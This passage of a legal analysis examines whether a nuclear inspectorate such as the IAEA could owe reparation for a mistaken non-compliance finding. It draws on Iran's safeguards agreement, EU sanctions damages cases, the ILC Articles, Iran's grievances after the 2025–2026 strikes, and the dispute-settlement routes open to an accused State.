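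The two sides also disagree about what the Agency may look for. According to the commentary, it may verify only the material a State has declared. Ford relies on Article 2 of Iran's agreement, which gives the Agency "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in Iran's peaceful activities. He argues that inspectors must therefore ask whether a State has left something out, and that Security Council resolutions later gave them further powers. The wording of Article 2 supports Ford, since it does not mention declared material. If the commentary were right, the Agency could act unlawfully even when its conclusion was true, because it would have had no power to investigate the matter.

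#### Errors of law

An inspectorate can have all its facts right and still misread a State's obligations. In 1976 Iran agreed to supply design information about any new nuclear facility, normally at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In February 2003 it accepted a stricter rule, which required the information as soon as it decided to build. In March 2007 Iran announced that it had "suspended" the change because its parliament had not ratified it. The Agency replied that neither party could alter the arrangement alone.

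The disagreement affects whether Iran broke its obligations by not disclosing the Fordow enrichment plant until 2009. Iran says construction began in 2007, after the suspension. Ford cites satellite images of building work between 2002 and 2004, well before the suspension, and concludes that Iran was in breach even if it had the right to suspend the stricter 2003 rule. He adds that the two sides adopted the 1976 rule in the same way, and that Iran accepts that rule as binding, which is a strong answer to the claim that such arrangements need ratification. But if a tribunal rejected that argument and also accepted Iran's date for the start of construction, the Agency would have accused Iran under a rule that no longer applied, and could not have discovered the mistake by taking new samples or measurements.

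#### How far the two sides really disagree

Ford and his opponents disagree less than the tone of their exchanges suggests. Ford himself writes that assessing compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as distinct from a safeguards agreement, is not the Agency's job. Their standards of proof also suit different accusations. It makes sense to require very strong evidence before anyone declares that a State has diverted uranium to a bomb, but that standard does not fit Article 19, which allows the Board to act because the evidence is incomplete.

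Joyner's view may also help an accused State less than it appears to. It weakens the position of governments that punish a State because of a finding, since they cannot treat it as a binding ruling. But if a finding is only one treaty party's preliminary opinion, adopting it in good faith resembles a government's mistaken complaint about a treaty partner, which is not normally a wrongful act. A State that wants compensation from the Agency has more to gain from arguing that findings have serious legal effects, so the Agency must prepare them with care.

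### How EU courts treat careless accusations

The European Union is an international organization whose own courts can order it to pay damages. Several of their cases concern people and companies that the EU wrongly connected with Iran's nuclear programme.

The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2016) explains the test in a claim by Mahmoud Jannatian, an Iranian who had worked in the energy sector. In 2008 the Council of the European Union, which is made up of member governments' ministers, put him on its sanctions list as deputy head of Iran's atomic energy organization, although he had left that organization in January 2007. The Council kept him on the list until June 2015 and argued that his former job justified the listing. The Court disagreed because the Council had no evidence that he had kept links with his old employer.

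A claimant can recover damages for an unjustified listing only by proving unlawful conduct, actual damage and a causal link between them. The conduct must also be a "sufficiently serious" breach of a rule that gives rights to individuals. The Court looks first at how much discretion the institution had. If the institution had little or none, any infringement may be serious enough. The Court also considers how complex the situation was, how clear the rule was, and whether the error was intentional or inexcusable. The EU is liable only for an irregularity that an authority using ordinary care and diligence would not have committed.

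The 2011 Articles contain no such threshold. Under Article 10, even a minor breach counts, and fault matters only if the obligation requires it. An accused State would therefore find it easier to establish a breach under the Articles once it had identified a duty that the inspectorate broke. Such a duty is easier to identify in EU law, because the EU courts expect the Council to have evidence for the reasons it gives.

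#### Safa Nicu Sepahan and later sanctions cases

Barakatt notes that the engineering company Safa Nicu Sepahan was the first claimant to win damages for a wrongful EU sanctions listing. It had asked for €7.66 million, including €2 million for damage to its reputation, and in November 2014 the General Court awarded it €50,000. According to European Sanctions' *EU court awards damages for 1st time in a sanctions case* (2014), the Council had apparently failed to check its facts or gather evidence for its accusation. The Court found that the listing had changed how other businesses treated the company, and that removing its name from the list was not enough to repair the harm.

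Both sides appealed, and the EU's highest court upheld the award in May 2017. The National Law Review reports that the court considered the Council's failure to produce evidence for three years a sufficiently serious breach. According to the law firm Gherson, the company received nothing for lost business because it had not adequately proved its losses or their cause.

In a related case over the Iranian company Fulmen, the General Court awarded a businessman named Mahmoudian €71,000 in 2019 for damage to his reputation and daily life. His name had stayed on the list for more than three years, and the Council lost its appeal in 2021, according to Tehran Bureau's *Fulmen v Council of the European Union*. The General Court had annulled Bank Refah Kargaran's listing, but in 2018 it refused damages because the bank had not proved a sufficiently serious breach, according to a case summary by the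 Court of Justice of the European Union.

These decisions depend on whether the Council had evidence when it acted, which could be a problem for a claimant whose proof of innocence appears later. Arms Control Law's *Should False Assumptions about Iran´s Nuclear Program be Reviewed by EU Courts?* (2015) raises this question about sanctions based on the assumption that Iran had a nuclear weapons programme. In 2015 the IAEA reported no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with possible military work, a narrower finding than that no such work had taken place. In Jannatian's case the General Court held that it could judge the listing only by the facts and law on which the Council had based it. The Court used this rule to stop the Council from adding new reasons afterwards, but the same reasoning could make it hard for a claimant to rely on evidence that nobody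 had at the time.

#### Investigators and nuclear inspectors

The Council imposes sanctions, so it resembles the governments that stopped selling chips to State A more than an inspectorate. Two other EU cases concern bodies that investigate. In *Franchet and Byk* (2008), the EU's anti-fraud office had sent national prosecutors files implicating two senior officials of the EU statistics agency without first hearing them, and information about the case had leaked to the press. The court awarded the two men €56,000 for distress and harm to their reputations. It based the award on how they were treated during the investigation, so they did not have to wait for a court to clear them of fraud.

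In *Staelen*, a woman complained to the European Ombudsman about how the European Parliament had handled a list of successful job candidates that included her. The Ombudsman accepted some of the Parliament's assertions without checking them properly. The woman received €7,000, but the EU's highest court stressed in 2017 that not every lapse in diligence by an investigator is a sufficiently serious breach. An inspectorate that repeated a government's intelligence without testing it could face a similar complaint if its treaty required it to investigate with care.

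A court has also reviewed a penalty for breaking nuclear safeguards. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) runs its own inspections of nuclear companies in the EU. In 1990 the European Commission placed the fuel manufacturer Advanced Nuclear Fuels under temporary administration after nuclear material left its German plant for the United States without the required declaration. The European Court of Justice dismissed the company's challenge in 1993. The case does not support claims for compensation, but it shows that judges can review a technical safeguards decision without ending inspections.

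The claimants in all these cases were individuals or companies, and the EU treaties gave them a court to sue in. State A would not have access to that court, and as a government it would not hold the individual rights that the EU test protects. It could cite the cases as examples of how a tribunal might judge care and diligence, but it would still have to show that the inspectorate's treaty imposes the duty.

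## What harm a report causes, and Iran's claims against the IAEA

A State that proves a breach must still show what harm the breach caused it. After a false accusation, most of the loss comes from decisions that other governments make, so the organization can argue that those governments caused the damage. Iran's complaints against the IAEA are an extreme case of this problem, because Iran says an Agency report helped bring about a war.

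### What a responsible organization owes

Article 31 of the 2011 Articles obliges an organization to make full reparation for the injury its wrongful act caused, including material and moral damage. In its commentary (*progetto di articoli sulla responsabilita internazionale delle organizzazioni internazionali*, 2011), the International Law Commission acknowledges that organizations often lack the money for this but does not accept that as an excuse. Under Article 34, reparation can be restitution, compensation or satisfaction, alone or in combination.

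Under Article 35, restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the wrongful act. The organization is excused if this is impossible, or if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. In State A's case, the inspectorate could withdraw the finding and notify every government that had received it, but it could not undo the 90 days State A spent without computer chips.

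Compensation covers any financial loss that restitution does not make good. Article 36 includes loss of profits "insofar as it is established", so State A would need contracts, prices and delivery schedules to support its figure of $400 million. Where full reparation requires interest, Article 38 adds it from the day the money was due. At a simple rate of 5 per cent a year, an inspectorate that paid $400 million two years late would owe another $40 million.

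Article 37 provides for satisfaction when restitution and compensation cannot make good an injury. Satisfaction can be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology, but it must not humiliate the organization. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, NATO's spokesman said that the alliance had acknowledged responsibility "clearly, unambiguously, quickly". An equally prompt admission from an inspectorate might help an accused government more than money, since it would give trading partners a reason to resume business.

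In June 1970, long before the Commission wrote its Articles, the IAEA's Director General wrote a note on the Agency's "international responsibility" in relation to safeguards. He accepted that satisfaction might sometimes be appropriate, but proposed to consider only restitution and compensation. The note is good evidence that the Agency expected safeguards to give rise to claims, though it does not establish that a mistaken finding would give rise to one.

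Organizations most often make reparation by paying compensation, as in the Congo settlements. The UN Secretary-General wrote to the Soviet Union in August 1965 that the UN's policy was to compensate people for damage for which it was "legally liable". The Commission treats the letter as a sign that the UN was paying for breaches of international law. This makes the settlements a somewhat stronger precedent than the UN's later reference to political reasons would suggest, although the Secretary-General also mentioned "equity and humanity" in the letter.

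#### Reductions for the victim's own part

Article 39 reduces reparation if the injured State contributed to its injury through a deliberate or negligent act or omission. In the Congo, the UN paid less for the shooting of a civilian vehicle because the driver had been negligent.

Suppose State A had test logs that would have exposed the grading error on day 30, but negligently withheld them until day 90. If its losses accrued evenly, about $267 million of the $400 million came after day 30. A tribunal could reduce the award for that period, though not necessarily to zero, since the inspectorate made the original mistake.

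#### Where the money comes from

Under Article 40, a responsible organization must take all appropriate measures under its rules to obtain the necessary funds from its members. Those rules may imply that members have a duty to contribute, even if they contain no provision on compensation, because an organization cannot work without money.

The injured State has no claim against the members just because the organization cannot pay. When the Commission asked governments about this in 2006, most that replied rejected such liability, as did the OPCW and the International Monetary Fund. Belarus suggested a special rule for organizations whose work involves dangerous resources.

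Iran shared the majority view, but told the Sixth Committee in 2009 that "the brunt of responsibility" should fall on members whose decision-making role had contributed to the injurious act. Under that approach, the governments that promoted a wrongful IAEA finding would bear most of the cost. The Commission did not adopt this approach. In its commentary, it instead advises organizations to prepare for claims, because an injured State may win its case and still have to wait for payment if the organization has not budgeted for it.

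### When another government makes the decision

The Articles require the organization's wrongful act to have caused the injury, but do not define causation. Under the Commission's commentary on the 2001 articles, which use the same wording for States, the breach must be a cause in fact and the injury must not be too remote from it. Tribunals have variously asked whether the harm was direct, foreseeable or of the kind the broken rule was meant to prevent.

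Even after a grave breach, a claim can fail if the claimant cannot show that the breach caused the harm. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it refused financial compensation because it could not conclude that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had complied. An accused State would similarly have to show that other governments would have acted differently without the false finding. If one of the three States had already decided to stop $100 million of chip sales for its own reasons, State A could recover at most $300 million.

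Remoteness is harder to predict. An inspectorate can argue that a sovereign government's free decision breaks the chain of causation between report and loss. State A can answer that governments set up inspectorates in order to act on their findings, and that a trade stoppage is therefore a foreseeable effect of a finding. The EU court accepted a similar argument when it compensated Safa Nicu Sepahan for a listing's effect on how other businesses behaved.

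The involvement of another party does not always reduce what a wrongdoer owes. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania had to pay for the full damage to British warships because it had failed to warn them of a minefield, although Britain had not proved that Albania laid the mines. However, the Commission cautions in its 2011 commentary that full reparation may not be the rule when an organization shares responsibility with States. State A might therefore recover only part of its loss from the inspectorate, even if nobody could determine exactly how much of the loss each party caused.

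Of the Articles, Article 17 comes closest to addressing the problem. It covers organizations that evade their own obligations by authorizing members to act. The organization is responsible only if a member acts "because of that authorization", which requires examining the role the authorization actually played. The UN Secretary-General took a narrow view of such responsibility in 1996, when he told Rwanda that the UN was not responsible for acts attributable to Opération Turquoise, a mission that the Security Council had authorized but that remained under national command.

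A finding of non-compliance authorizes even less than the Council did in Rwanda, because it does not permit anyone to use force or break a trade treaty. Some claims for lost trade remain possible, but a claim becomes weaker the further the other government's reaction departs from what the inspectorate's treaty provides for. A claim over halted shipments of a controlled product would be stronger than one over the bombing of the accused State's laboratories, even if the attacker cited the finding as justification, because halting shipments is a fairly predictable response to a finding.

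### Iran and the IAEA from May 2025 to December 2026

In November 2024, the Board asked for a full assessment of Iran's outstanding safeguards issues. In the resulting report, dated 31 May 2025, the IAEA stated that Iran had not given technically credible explanations for signs of undeclared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It assessed that these places had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s.

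The report's findings about the present were more cautious. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, notes that the Agency found "no credible indication of an ongoing, undeclared structured nuclear programme". The secretariat said some of Iran's behaviour was contrary to its obligations, but did not itself find Iran in non-compliance.

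The Board did so on 12 June, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Israel began attacking Iran the next day, and the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz on 22 June.

#### Complaints and threats

Iran complained to Director General Rafael Grossi on the first day of the attacks. Its letter, which the Agency circulated as *INFCIRC/1301* (2025), reproached him over his response to Iran's repeated warnings about Israeli threats to its nuclear facilities. A week later Iran complained to the UN. Its *Lettre datée du 20 juin 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général* (2025) accused Grossi of serious failures to carry out his responsibilities under the IAEA Statute.

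Both letters complained about what Grossi had failed to do, not about a false report. Iran directed its demand for reparations elsewhere. On 28 June, its foreign minister asked the Security Council to hold Israel and the United States accountable for the attacks, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Iran Urges UN Action Over Aggression by Israel Regime*.

In a call with French President Emmanuel Macron on 29 June, President Masoud Pezeshkian also accused the Agency of "presenting false reports", according to RUSI. On 2 July the deputy head of the judiciary, Ali Mozaffari, accused Grossi personally of "deceptive actions and falsified reports" that he said had helped make the strikes possible. He added that Iran might try Grossi in absentia, according to Iran International's *IAEA chief Grossi 'must be held accountable,' Iranian judiciary official says* (2025). A hardline newspaper had already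 called for Grossi's arrest and execution, a call that Britain, France and Germany condemned. To try Grossi, Iran would have to disregard his immunity as Director General.

In November 2025, 76 members of parliament urged the justice minister to file international complaints against Donald Trump, Benjamin Netanyahu and Grossi. The members gave no details of the complaints, according to Iran International's *Iranian MPs urge legal action against Trump, Netanyahu and Grossi* (2025).

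A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. In early April, Iran's atomic energy organization announced that it would take legal action over Grossi's "inaction", according to Iranian state media reports relayed in Libnanews' *Tehran accuses IAEA head of inaction after nuclear site attacks* (2026). The same complaint had appeared in the June 2025 letters.

#### The referral and the court cases

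Inspectors could not visit the damaged sites after June 2025 because Iran had suspended cooperation. In June 2026 the Board demanded immediate information about Iran's uranium and access to it, according to The New Indian Express' *IAEA head urges Iran to reengage as western powers seek UN referral* (2026). The Arms Control Association describes that decision as a finding that Iran was non-compliant because it refused access.

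On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Under the draft, Grossi was to send the new resolution with "the previously adopted resolutions", according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The referral therefore rests on both the old questions about undeclared sites and Iran's conduct after the attacks.

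Iran denies any non-compliance. Its foreign ministry spokesman said that the Israeli and American attacks caused what the Board calls non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the Agency told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". These are serious answers to a complaint about access since June 2025, but they cannot explain the Board's finding of 12 June, which it adopted before the first strike.

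Iran has since gone to court over the wars. On 22 November 2026 Vice-President Majid Ansari said that Iran had registered a claim over the June 2025 war at the Iran–US Claims Tribunal and was about to register another over the 2026 war. Anadolu's *İran, ABD ve 4 Avrupa ülkesinde, savaş suçları iddiasıyla hukuki süreç başlattı* (2026) reports that he also announced cases in the courts of the United States and four European countries. Eight days later, *Iran pursues legal action against Trump, Netanyahu in three European countries* (2026), from state television's Press TV, described legal action in three European countries.

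Neither account names the IAEA or Grossi as a defendant. Iranian officials have threatened Grossi with legal action several times, but by early December 2026 no claim against him or the Agency appears to have become public. As a result, no tribunal has tested the evidence for Iran's allegations.

### The Iranian legal argument

In *Analysis of the Legal Responsibility of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the Iranian doctoral researchers Saeedghaderi, Mirzamani and Tolouei make a fuller case than the officials. They argue that the May 2025 report lacked sufficient technical documentation and contradicted the Agency's earlier reports. They also say the Agency violated the principles of neutrality, transparency and verification by publishing it when tensions were already high.

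They claim that the report played a "direct role" in justifying Israel's attack on infrastructure and the killing of civilians. They regard this as indirect participation in the international crime of aggression, for which they say the organization should bear institutional and civil liability.

They also accuse Grossi personally. They argue that he could be complicit in aggression because he knew of the situation and made "contradictory and false statements" to an emergency Board meeting on 16 June, and that his functional immunity would not prevent prosecution. They propose criminal and civil proceedings, action in the UN's political bodies and prosecution in national courts under universal jurisdiction, which allows a State to try certain grave crimes wherever they occurred. They defend Iran's right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and call for the IAEA to reform how it reports.

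The criminal charge is the weakest part of the argument. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, limits the crime of aggression to people in a position to control or direct a State's political or military action. The head of an inspectorate does not command any State's forces. If the Court's definition applies, Grossi could not be guilty of this crime even if he had known the report was false.

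The claim against the Agency would fit better under Article 14 of the 2011 Articles, which covers organizations that aid or assist a State in a wrongful act. Iran would have to prove that the Agency knew the circumstances of the attack and intended its report to facilitate the attack. The Board had requested the report seven months before the war, which suggests that the Agency published it to meet that request. Iran would not have to prove intent if it claimed instead that the Agency broke their safeguards agreement, but it would have to identify the article breached and show how the breach led to the strikes.

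### Replies to Iran

The Board's June 2025 resolution commends the "professional, independent and impartial efforts" of the IAEA's staff (IAEA, 2025). This is weak evidence of their neutrality, since the Board had requested the report and was about to act on it. The history of the case is stronger evidence. RUSI notes that concerns about Iran's programme span several Directors General and many technical reports, and that the May report largely repeated them. It therefore finds the charge of politically driven conclusions unconvincing, though it concedes that Iran may have a point about politics on the Board. The United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored the resolution, and many members did not vote for it.

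Iran would also have to address the unanswered questions about the three sites. If the report was wrong about them, Iran could refute it with records or a credible explanation of the uranium traces. If Iran withheld information, the Agency could invoke Article 39 to reduce any compensation. Nobody has proved the finding wrong. The finding concerned cooperation and undeclared material, so the absence of a current weapons programme would not refute it.

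Grossi has answered the charge that he ignored the attacks. In *IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran* (2025), he told the Security Council on 20 June that they had caused "a sharp degradation in nuclear safety and security". He also condemned military attacks on nuclear installations and called for restraint. Iran wanted stronger action, but the IAEA has no power to stop a war. It is hard to see what else he could have done to prevent the damage.

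The attackers' own decision to strike is the most difficult obstacle to Iran's claims. According to RUSI, Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for striking. An operation on that scale must also have taken longer to prepare than the one day between the Board's vote and the first strikes. The May report came thirteen days before the strikes, which left more time for it to influence the decision, but still not much.

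Some evidence supports Iran's case. According to SIPRI, the United States said the Director General's latest report "shows clearly" that Iran was accelerating its nuclear activities without a credible civilian justification. The Agency's work thus helped at least one attacker justify itself. But a government can quote a report to support a decision it would have made anyway, so Iran would need evidence of how Israeli and American leaders made theirs.

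The attacks also went far beyond anything the Agency had requested. Masumy and Malakouti, in *The Erosion of Authority*, say that Israel and the United States praised the Board's resolution and then bypassed the procedure it was part of, which could have brought the matter to the Security Council. They argue that the strikes were unlawful because Iran had no nuclear weapon, an attack was not imminent and talks were still under way. Lawyers disagree on this, and Masumy and Malakouti cite Michael Schmitt as arguing that the strikes could be lawful. If the strikes were unlawful, Iran's natural claim for the damage is against the States that carried them out, as its own court cases reflect.

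Economic losses raise a separate causal problem. The UN sanctions on Iran that returned in 2025 came from earlier Security Council resolutions that the 2015 nuclear deal had suspended. The Arms Control Association connects their return to the failure of talks on restoring the deal, so Iran could not simply add the cost of those sanctions to a claim over the June 2025 finding.

Iran has accused the Agency of sharing sensitive nuclear data with Israel and the United States, Iran International reports. If Iran could prove this, it would avoid several of these difficulties. An unauthorized disclosure would breach Article 5 of the safeguards agreement whether or not the May report was accurate. If the attackers had used the data to choose targets, the causal link to particular damage would also be much closer. Without evidence of a disclosure and of how the attackers used the data, this remains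 an allegation.

### The World Bank's corrected rankings

The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports show how an organization can correct a published assessment without paying compensation. The reports ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments used the rankings to attract investors. A poor rank could damage a country's reputation in a similar way to an accusation of breaking a treaty.

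In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that changes in method had unfairly lowered Chile's ranking, and apologized to Chile. The country had fallen from 34th to 55th, mostly during the presidency of Michelle Bachelet. Romer suggested that political motives might have played a part, but soon retracted this, saying he had seen no sign of manipulation. Bachelet's government asked the Bank for a full investigation. An outside audit that the Bank commissioned found no evidence of political manipulation in Chile's data.

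The Bank did find irregularities affecting other countries. It suspended the reports in August 2020 and published corrected ranks that December.

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |

Azerbaijan most resembles a wrongly accused State, because the irregularities made it look worse than it was. The irregularities also harmed Jordan. According to an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, staff changed Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would replace Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. The Bank published that investigation in September 2021 and ended the reports.

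The Bank announced no compensation for any of these countries. Chile had publicly sought an investigation rather than damages. A claim for damages would have been difficult because Chile would have had to identify an obligation that the Bank owed it, then find investors who had gone elsewhere because of the ranking rather than taxes, wages or the price of copper. State A could trace its loss more easily because it knows which three governments stopped the shipments and when.

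## Which forums an accused State can use

A State that can prove a breach and its losses still needs a body with the power to decide its claim. Immunity usually prevents national courts from hearing a case against an inspectorate. The State can instead use the procedures in its agreement with the inspectorate, go to the ICJ, or bring claims against other governments. If these fail, it may pressure the organization by withholding something it owes, but the law allows this only within narrow limits. The main routes for a State with a safeguards agreement like Iran's are as follows.

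| Route | Who can start it | Possible result | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation (Article 20) | The State or the IAEA | Whatever both accept | Neither side has to concede anything |
| Hearing before the Board (Article 21) | The State | Correction or withdrawal of the finding | The Board reviews its own decision |
| Arbitration (Article 22) | The State or the IAEA | A binding decision | Excludes disputes over Article 19 findings |
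| ICJ advisory opinion | The IAEA's Board or General Conference, or the UN General Assembly | A legal opinion, usually not binding | The State needs the votes of other governments |
| Case against another State | The accused State | A binding judgment | The other State must have accepted the court's jurisdiction |
| Countermeasures | The accused State | Pressure, but no decision | The State acts at its own risk |

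### Consultation, a hearing and arbitration

Article 20 requires Iran and the IAEA to consult, if either asks, on any question about the agreement's interpretation or application. Article 21 lets Iran bring such a question to the Board and take part in the discussion. This is probably the quickest route for a State with new evidence, such as a second laboratory result, because the Board can correct its own finding. But the State must persuade some of the governments that voted against it. On 9 September 2026, Najafi referred the governors to an explanatory note setting out Iran's objections to the Director General's latest report (*Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, 2026), but the Board still voted that day to report Iran to the Security Council.

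Article 22 provides for arbitration. Iran and the Agency each appoint one arbitrator, and those two choose a chairman. If either side fails to appoint an arbitrator within 30 days, or the two arbitrators cannot agree on a chairman in that time, either side can ask the President of the ICJ to make the appointment. So neither side can stop the case by refusing to take part. Two of the three arbitrators must agree on any decision, which then binds both parties.

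Under Article 18, the Board can require Iran to take action that is "essential and urgent" for verification even while arbitration is under way. The Board used those words in its June 2025 resolution, according to a later IAEA report.

The major gap is that Article 22 excludes disputes "with regard to a finding by the Board under Article 19" and disputes over any action the Board takes because of such a finding.

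#### How the exclusion came about

Fisher and Mayhew trace the exclusion to the negotiations on the IAEA's model agreement. The negotiators adopted the consultation clause without debate and the hearing clause without dissent. They valued the hearing clause mainly because it let States without a seat on the Board take part in discussions of their own disputes. They argued more about whether arbitrators should be able to decide disputes over possible diversion of nuclear material. The secretariat proposed to exclude these disputes, and the member States agreed because they did not want arbitration to weaken the Agency's powers over non-compliance.

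Neither the Agency nor any State had invoked arbitration under a safeguards agreement when Fisher and Mayhew wrote in 2022. They argue that arbitration would have been impossible in all six cases reported to the Security Council, because each concerned the Agency's inability to verify that no material had been diverted. Neither Iran nor the Agency appears to have invoked it since, even after the findings of 2025 and 2026.

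Their conclusion may be too broad. In June 2025 the Board made two findings against Iran. In paragraph 3 of its resolution it found that Iran's failures constituted non-compliance, and in paragraph 4 it found that the Agency was "not able to verify" that there had been no diversion. Only paragraph 4 uses the words of Article 19. Iran could argue that paragraph 3 raises an ordinary dispute about what the agreement required it to declare, which arbitrators may decide. The Agency could reply that both findings rest on the same facts and that the negotiators meant to keep non-compliance away from arbitrators. The wording gives Iran a reasonable argument, but the negotiating history favours the Agency, and the paragraph 4 finding would stand even if Iran won on paragraph 3.

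Fisher and Mayhew also explain why both sides might avoid arbitration. A defeat could damage the Agency's credibility, and a State that lost might appear petulant. If a State won, others might bring unjustified claims. Fisher and Mayhew would still keep arbitration for disputes that do not concern diversion, such as a State's prolonged obstruction of inspectors.

#### Whether a damages claim could avoid the exclusion

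Article 17 of the safeguards agreement leaves claims for damage from safeguards to international law, without naming a forum. Iran could argue that these claims can go to arbitration under Article 22, since a dispute over Article 17 is a dispute about applying the agreement. On this reading, Article 22's exclusion of disputes over findings doesn't cover a claim for money, because such a claim leaves the finding in force. The arbitrators would decide only whether the Agency had carried out safeguards unlawfully and what that had cost Iran.

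The Agency could answer that "with regard to" is a broad phrase. Arbitrators could hardly award damages for a finding without first deciding that it was unlawful. If a State could avoid the exclusion by claiming damages, the exclusion would protect very little.

The Agency's reading is stronger for losses that result from the finding itself, while Iran's is stronger for losses that do not depend on it. If inspectors carelessly destroyed equipment worth $2 million, and the Board later adopted an Article 19 finding that cost the State $400 million in trade, a tribunal could probably award only the $2 million. The State could also take a leak of secret data to arbitration, because it could prove the leak without challenging any finding.

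Article 22 mentions only findings by the Board, not reports by the secretariat, so Iran could try to bring a claim over the Director General's report of 31 May 2025 alone. It would have to show that the report caused its losses independently of the Board's finding twelve days later.

### The International Court of Justice

Under Article 34 of the ICJ's Statute, only States may be parties to cases before the Court, so an international organization can give the Court information but cannot sue or be sued there. Governments adopted this rule for the Court's predecessor in 1920 and kept it in 1945, although the UN and other organizations were by then taking on important tasks. Changing it would require the same procedure as amending the UN Charter, including ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council.

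#### Advisory opinions

Organizations can ask the Court for advisory opinions. Article XVII of the IAEA Statute allows the Board or the General Conference, in which all members sit, to request one on any legal question within the scope of the Agency's activities. The UN General Assembly must authorize these requests. It gave a general authorization in 1957, which the Agency has never used.

An opinion from the Court could settle some of the legal arguments about Iran. Russia, China and Iran said in September 2026 that the decision to report Iran "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association. Whether the Board had the power to make that decision is a suitable question for the Court, but either the Board itself or a majority in the General Conference would have to ask it.

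An accused State can also try to persuade the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. Serbia did this in 2008 over Kosovo's declaration of independence, winning the vote by 77 to 6 with 74 abstentions, but the Court's opinion went against it. A wrongly accused State would face the same risk, and the Court might answer only the legal question, without deciding whether a laboratory result was correct.

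Advisory opinions do not normally bind anyone, but some treaties, including the agreements on the immunities of the UN and the IAEA, make them binding on the parties. An accused State could therefore obtain a binding answer on whether an inspector is immune, but not on whether the inspector's report was wrong.

#### Suing another State

An accused State can sue another State at the ICJ if both have accepted the Court's jurisdiction, either generally or in a treaty that covers the dispute. A trade treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over such disputes would allow State A to sue a government that stopped selling it chips.

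The IAEA Statute may provide another basis. Article XVII sends unsettled disputes about the Statute to the Court, and Article VII forbids members to try to influence the Agency's staff. If one member had secretly pressed inspectors to change a conclusion about another, the accused State could argue that this was a dispute about Article VII. The government that applied the pressure might object that the case really concerned the Agency's conduct, which the Court could not judge, but the Court rejected a similar objection in its 2011 judgment on Greece's conduct within NATO.

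Iran has filed its claim against the United States with the Iran–US Claims Tribunal in The Hague, set up under the Algiers Accords of 1981. VOI's *Iran Files Lawsuit Against the US to Arbitrate Court* reports that Iran is seeking full compensation for the damage and an end to American interference. The claim relies on the accords, in which the United States pledged not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs "politically or militarily". Aceris Law, a law firm, considers the tribunal potentially available for disputes over how the two governments have carried out the accords. The tribunal could not order the IAEA or Israel to pay, because neither is a party to the accords.

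### Appeals from the civil aviation council

States sometimes let judges review a political body's decision, as they did for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport. Under Article 84 of its founding treaty, ICAO's Council decides disputes between members about the treaty, and the losing State can appeal to the ICJ or an arbitral tribunal.

In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar complained to the ICAO Council. The four States argued that the Council could not hear the case because the closure was a lawful countermeasure to Qatar's breaches of obligations unrelated to aviation. The Council rejected this objection, and in July 2020 the ICJ dismissed the four States' appeals, holding that a defence based on other areas of law did not deprive the Council of jurisdiction.

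In September 2025 Russia appealed to the Court against a Council decision that it had broken its obligations in the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. The appeal lets Russia challenge a finding by a body of governments before independent judges, which is why an accused State might want such a right.

The comparison is limited because ICAO's Council decides claims by one State against another, whereas the IAEA Board usually acts on a report from its own secretariat, with no State as the formal accuser. Appeals from the ICAO Council are between the same States, so ICAO is never the defendant. An appeal could overturn a wrong finding, but it would not necessarily make the organization pay compensation.

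### Settlement clauses in other inspection treaties

Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention and Article VI of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have almost identical rules on disputes. Both cover disputes between members and disputes between a member and the organization. The parties must consult and try to settle the matter by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. They can refer it to the ICJ only "by mutual consent". The Court's Statute still applies, so only a dispute between States can become an ordinary case there.

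Under both treaties, the Executive Council can offer its help, call on members to start a settlement process, and recommend a time limit. The Council and the conference of all members can each ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorizes the request.

In practice, both clauses give an accused State less than Article 22 of Iran's safeguards agreement does, although only Article 22 excludes findings of non-compliance. Iran can force the IAEA into arbitration over a leak or a damaged laboratory, while a member of the OPCW needs the organization's agreement to get a binding decision on a similar claim.

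### What the Commission's guidelines would change

The International Law Commission deals with such gaps in guidelines 3 to 6 of its draft on disputes involving organizations. Guideline 3 says that this part of the draft covers disputes between organizations or between organizations and States. Guideline 4 recommends settling them "in good faith and in a spirit of cooperation" by whatever means suit the dispute. Guideline 5 recommends making those means, including arbitration and judicial settlement, more widely accessible. Guideline 6 requires arbitration and judicial settlement to have independent and impartial adjudicators and to follow due process.

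Phoebe Okowa, who chaired the drafting committee in 2024, explained that the committee used "should" in guideline 4 because it was not clear that organizations have a general duty to settle disputes peacefully, as States do under the UN Charter. She said it used "shall" in guideline 6 because it considered fair procedure an existing obligation.

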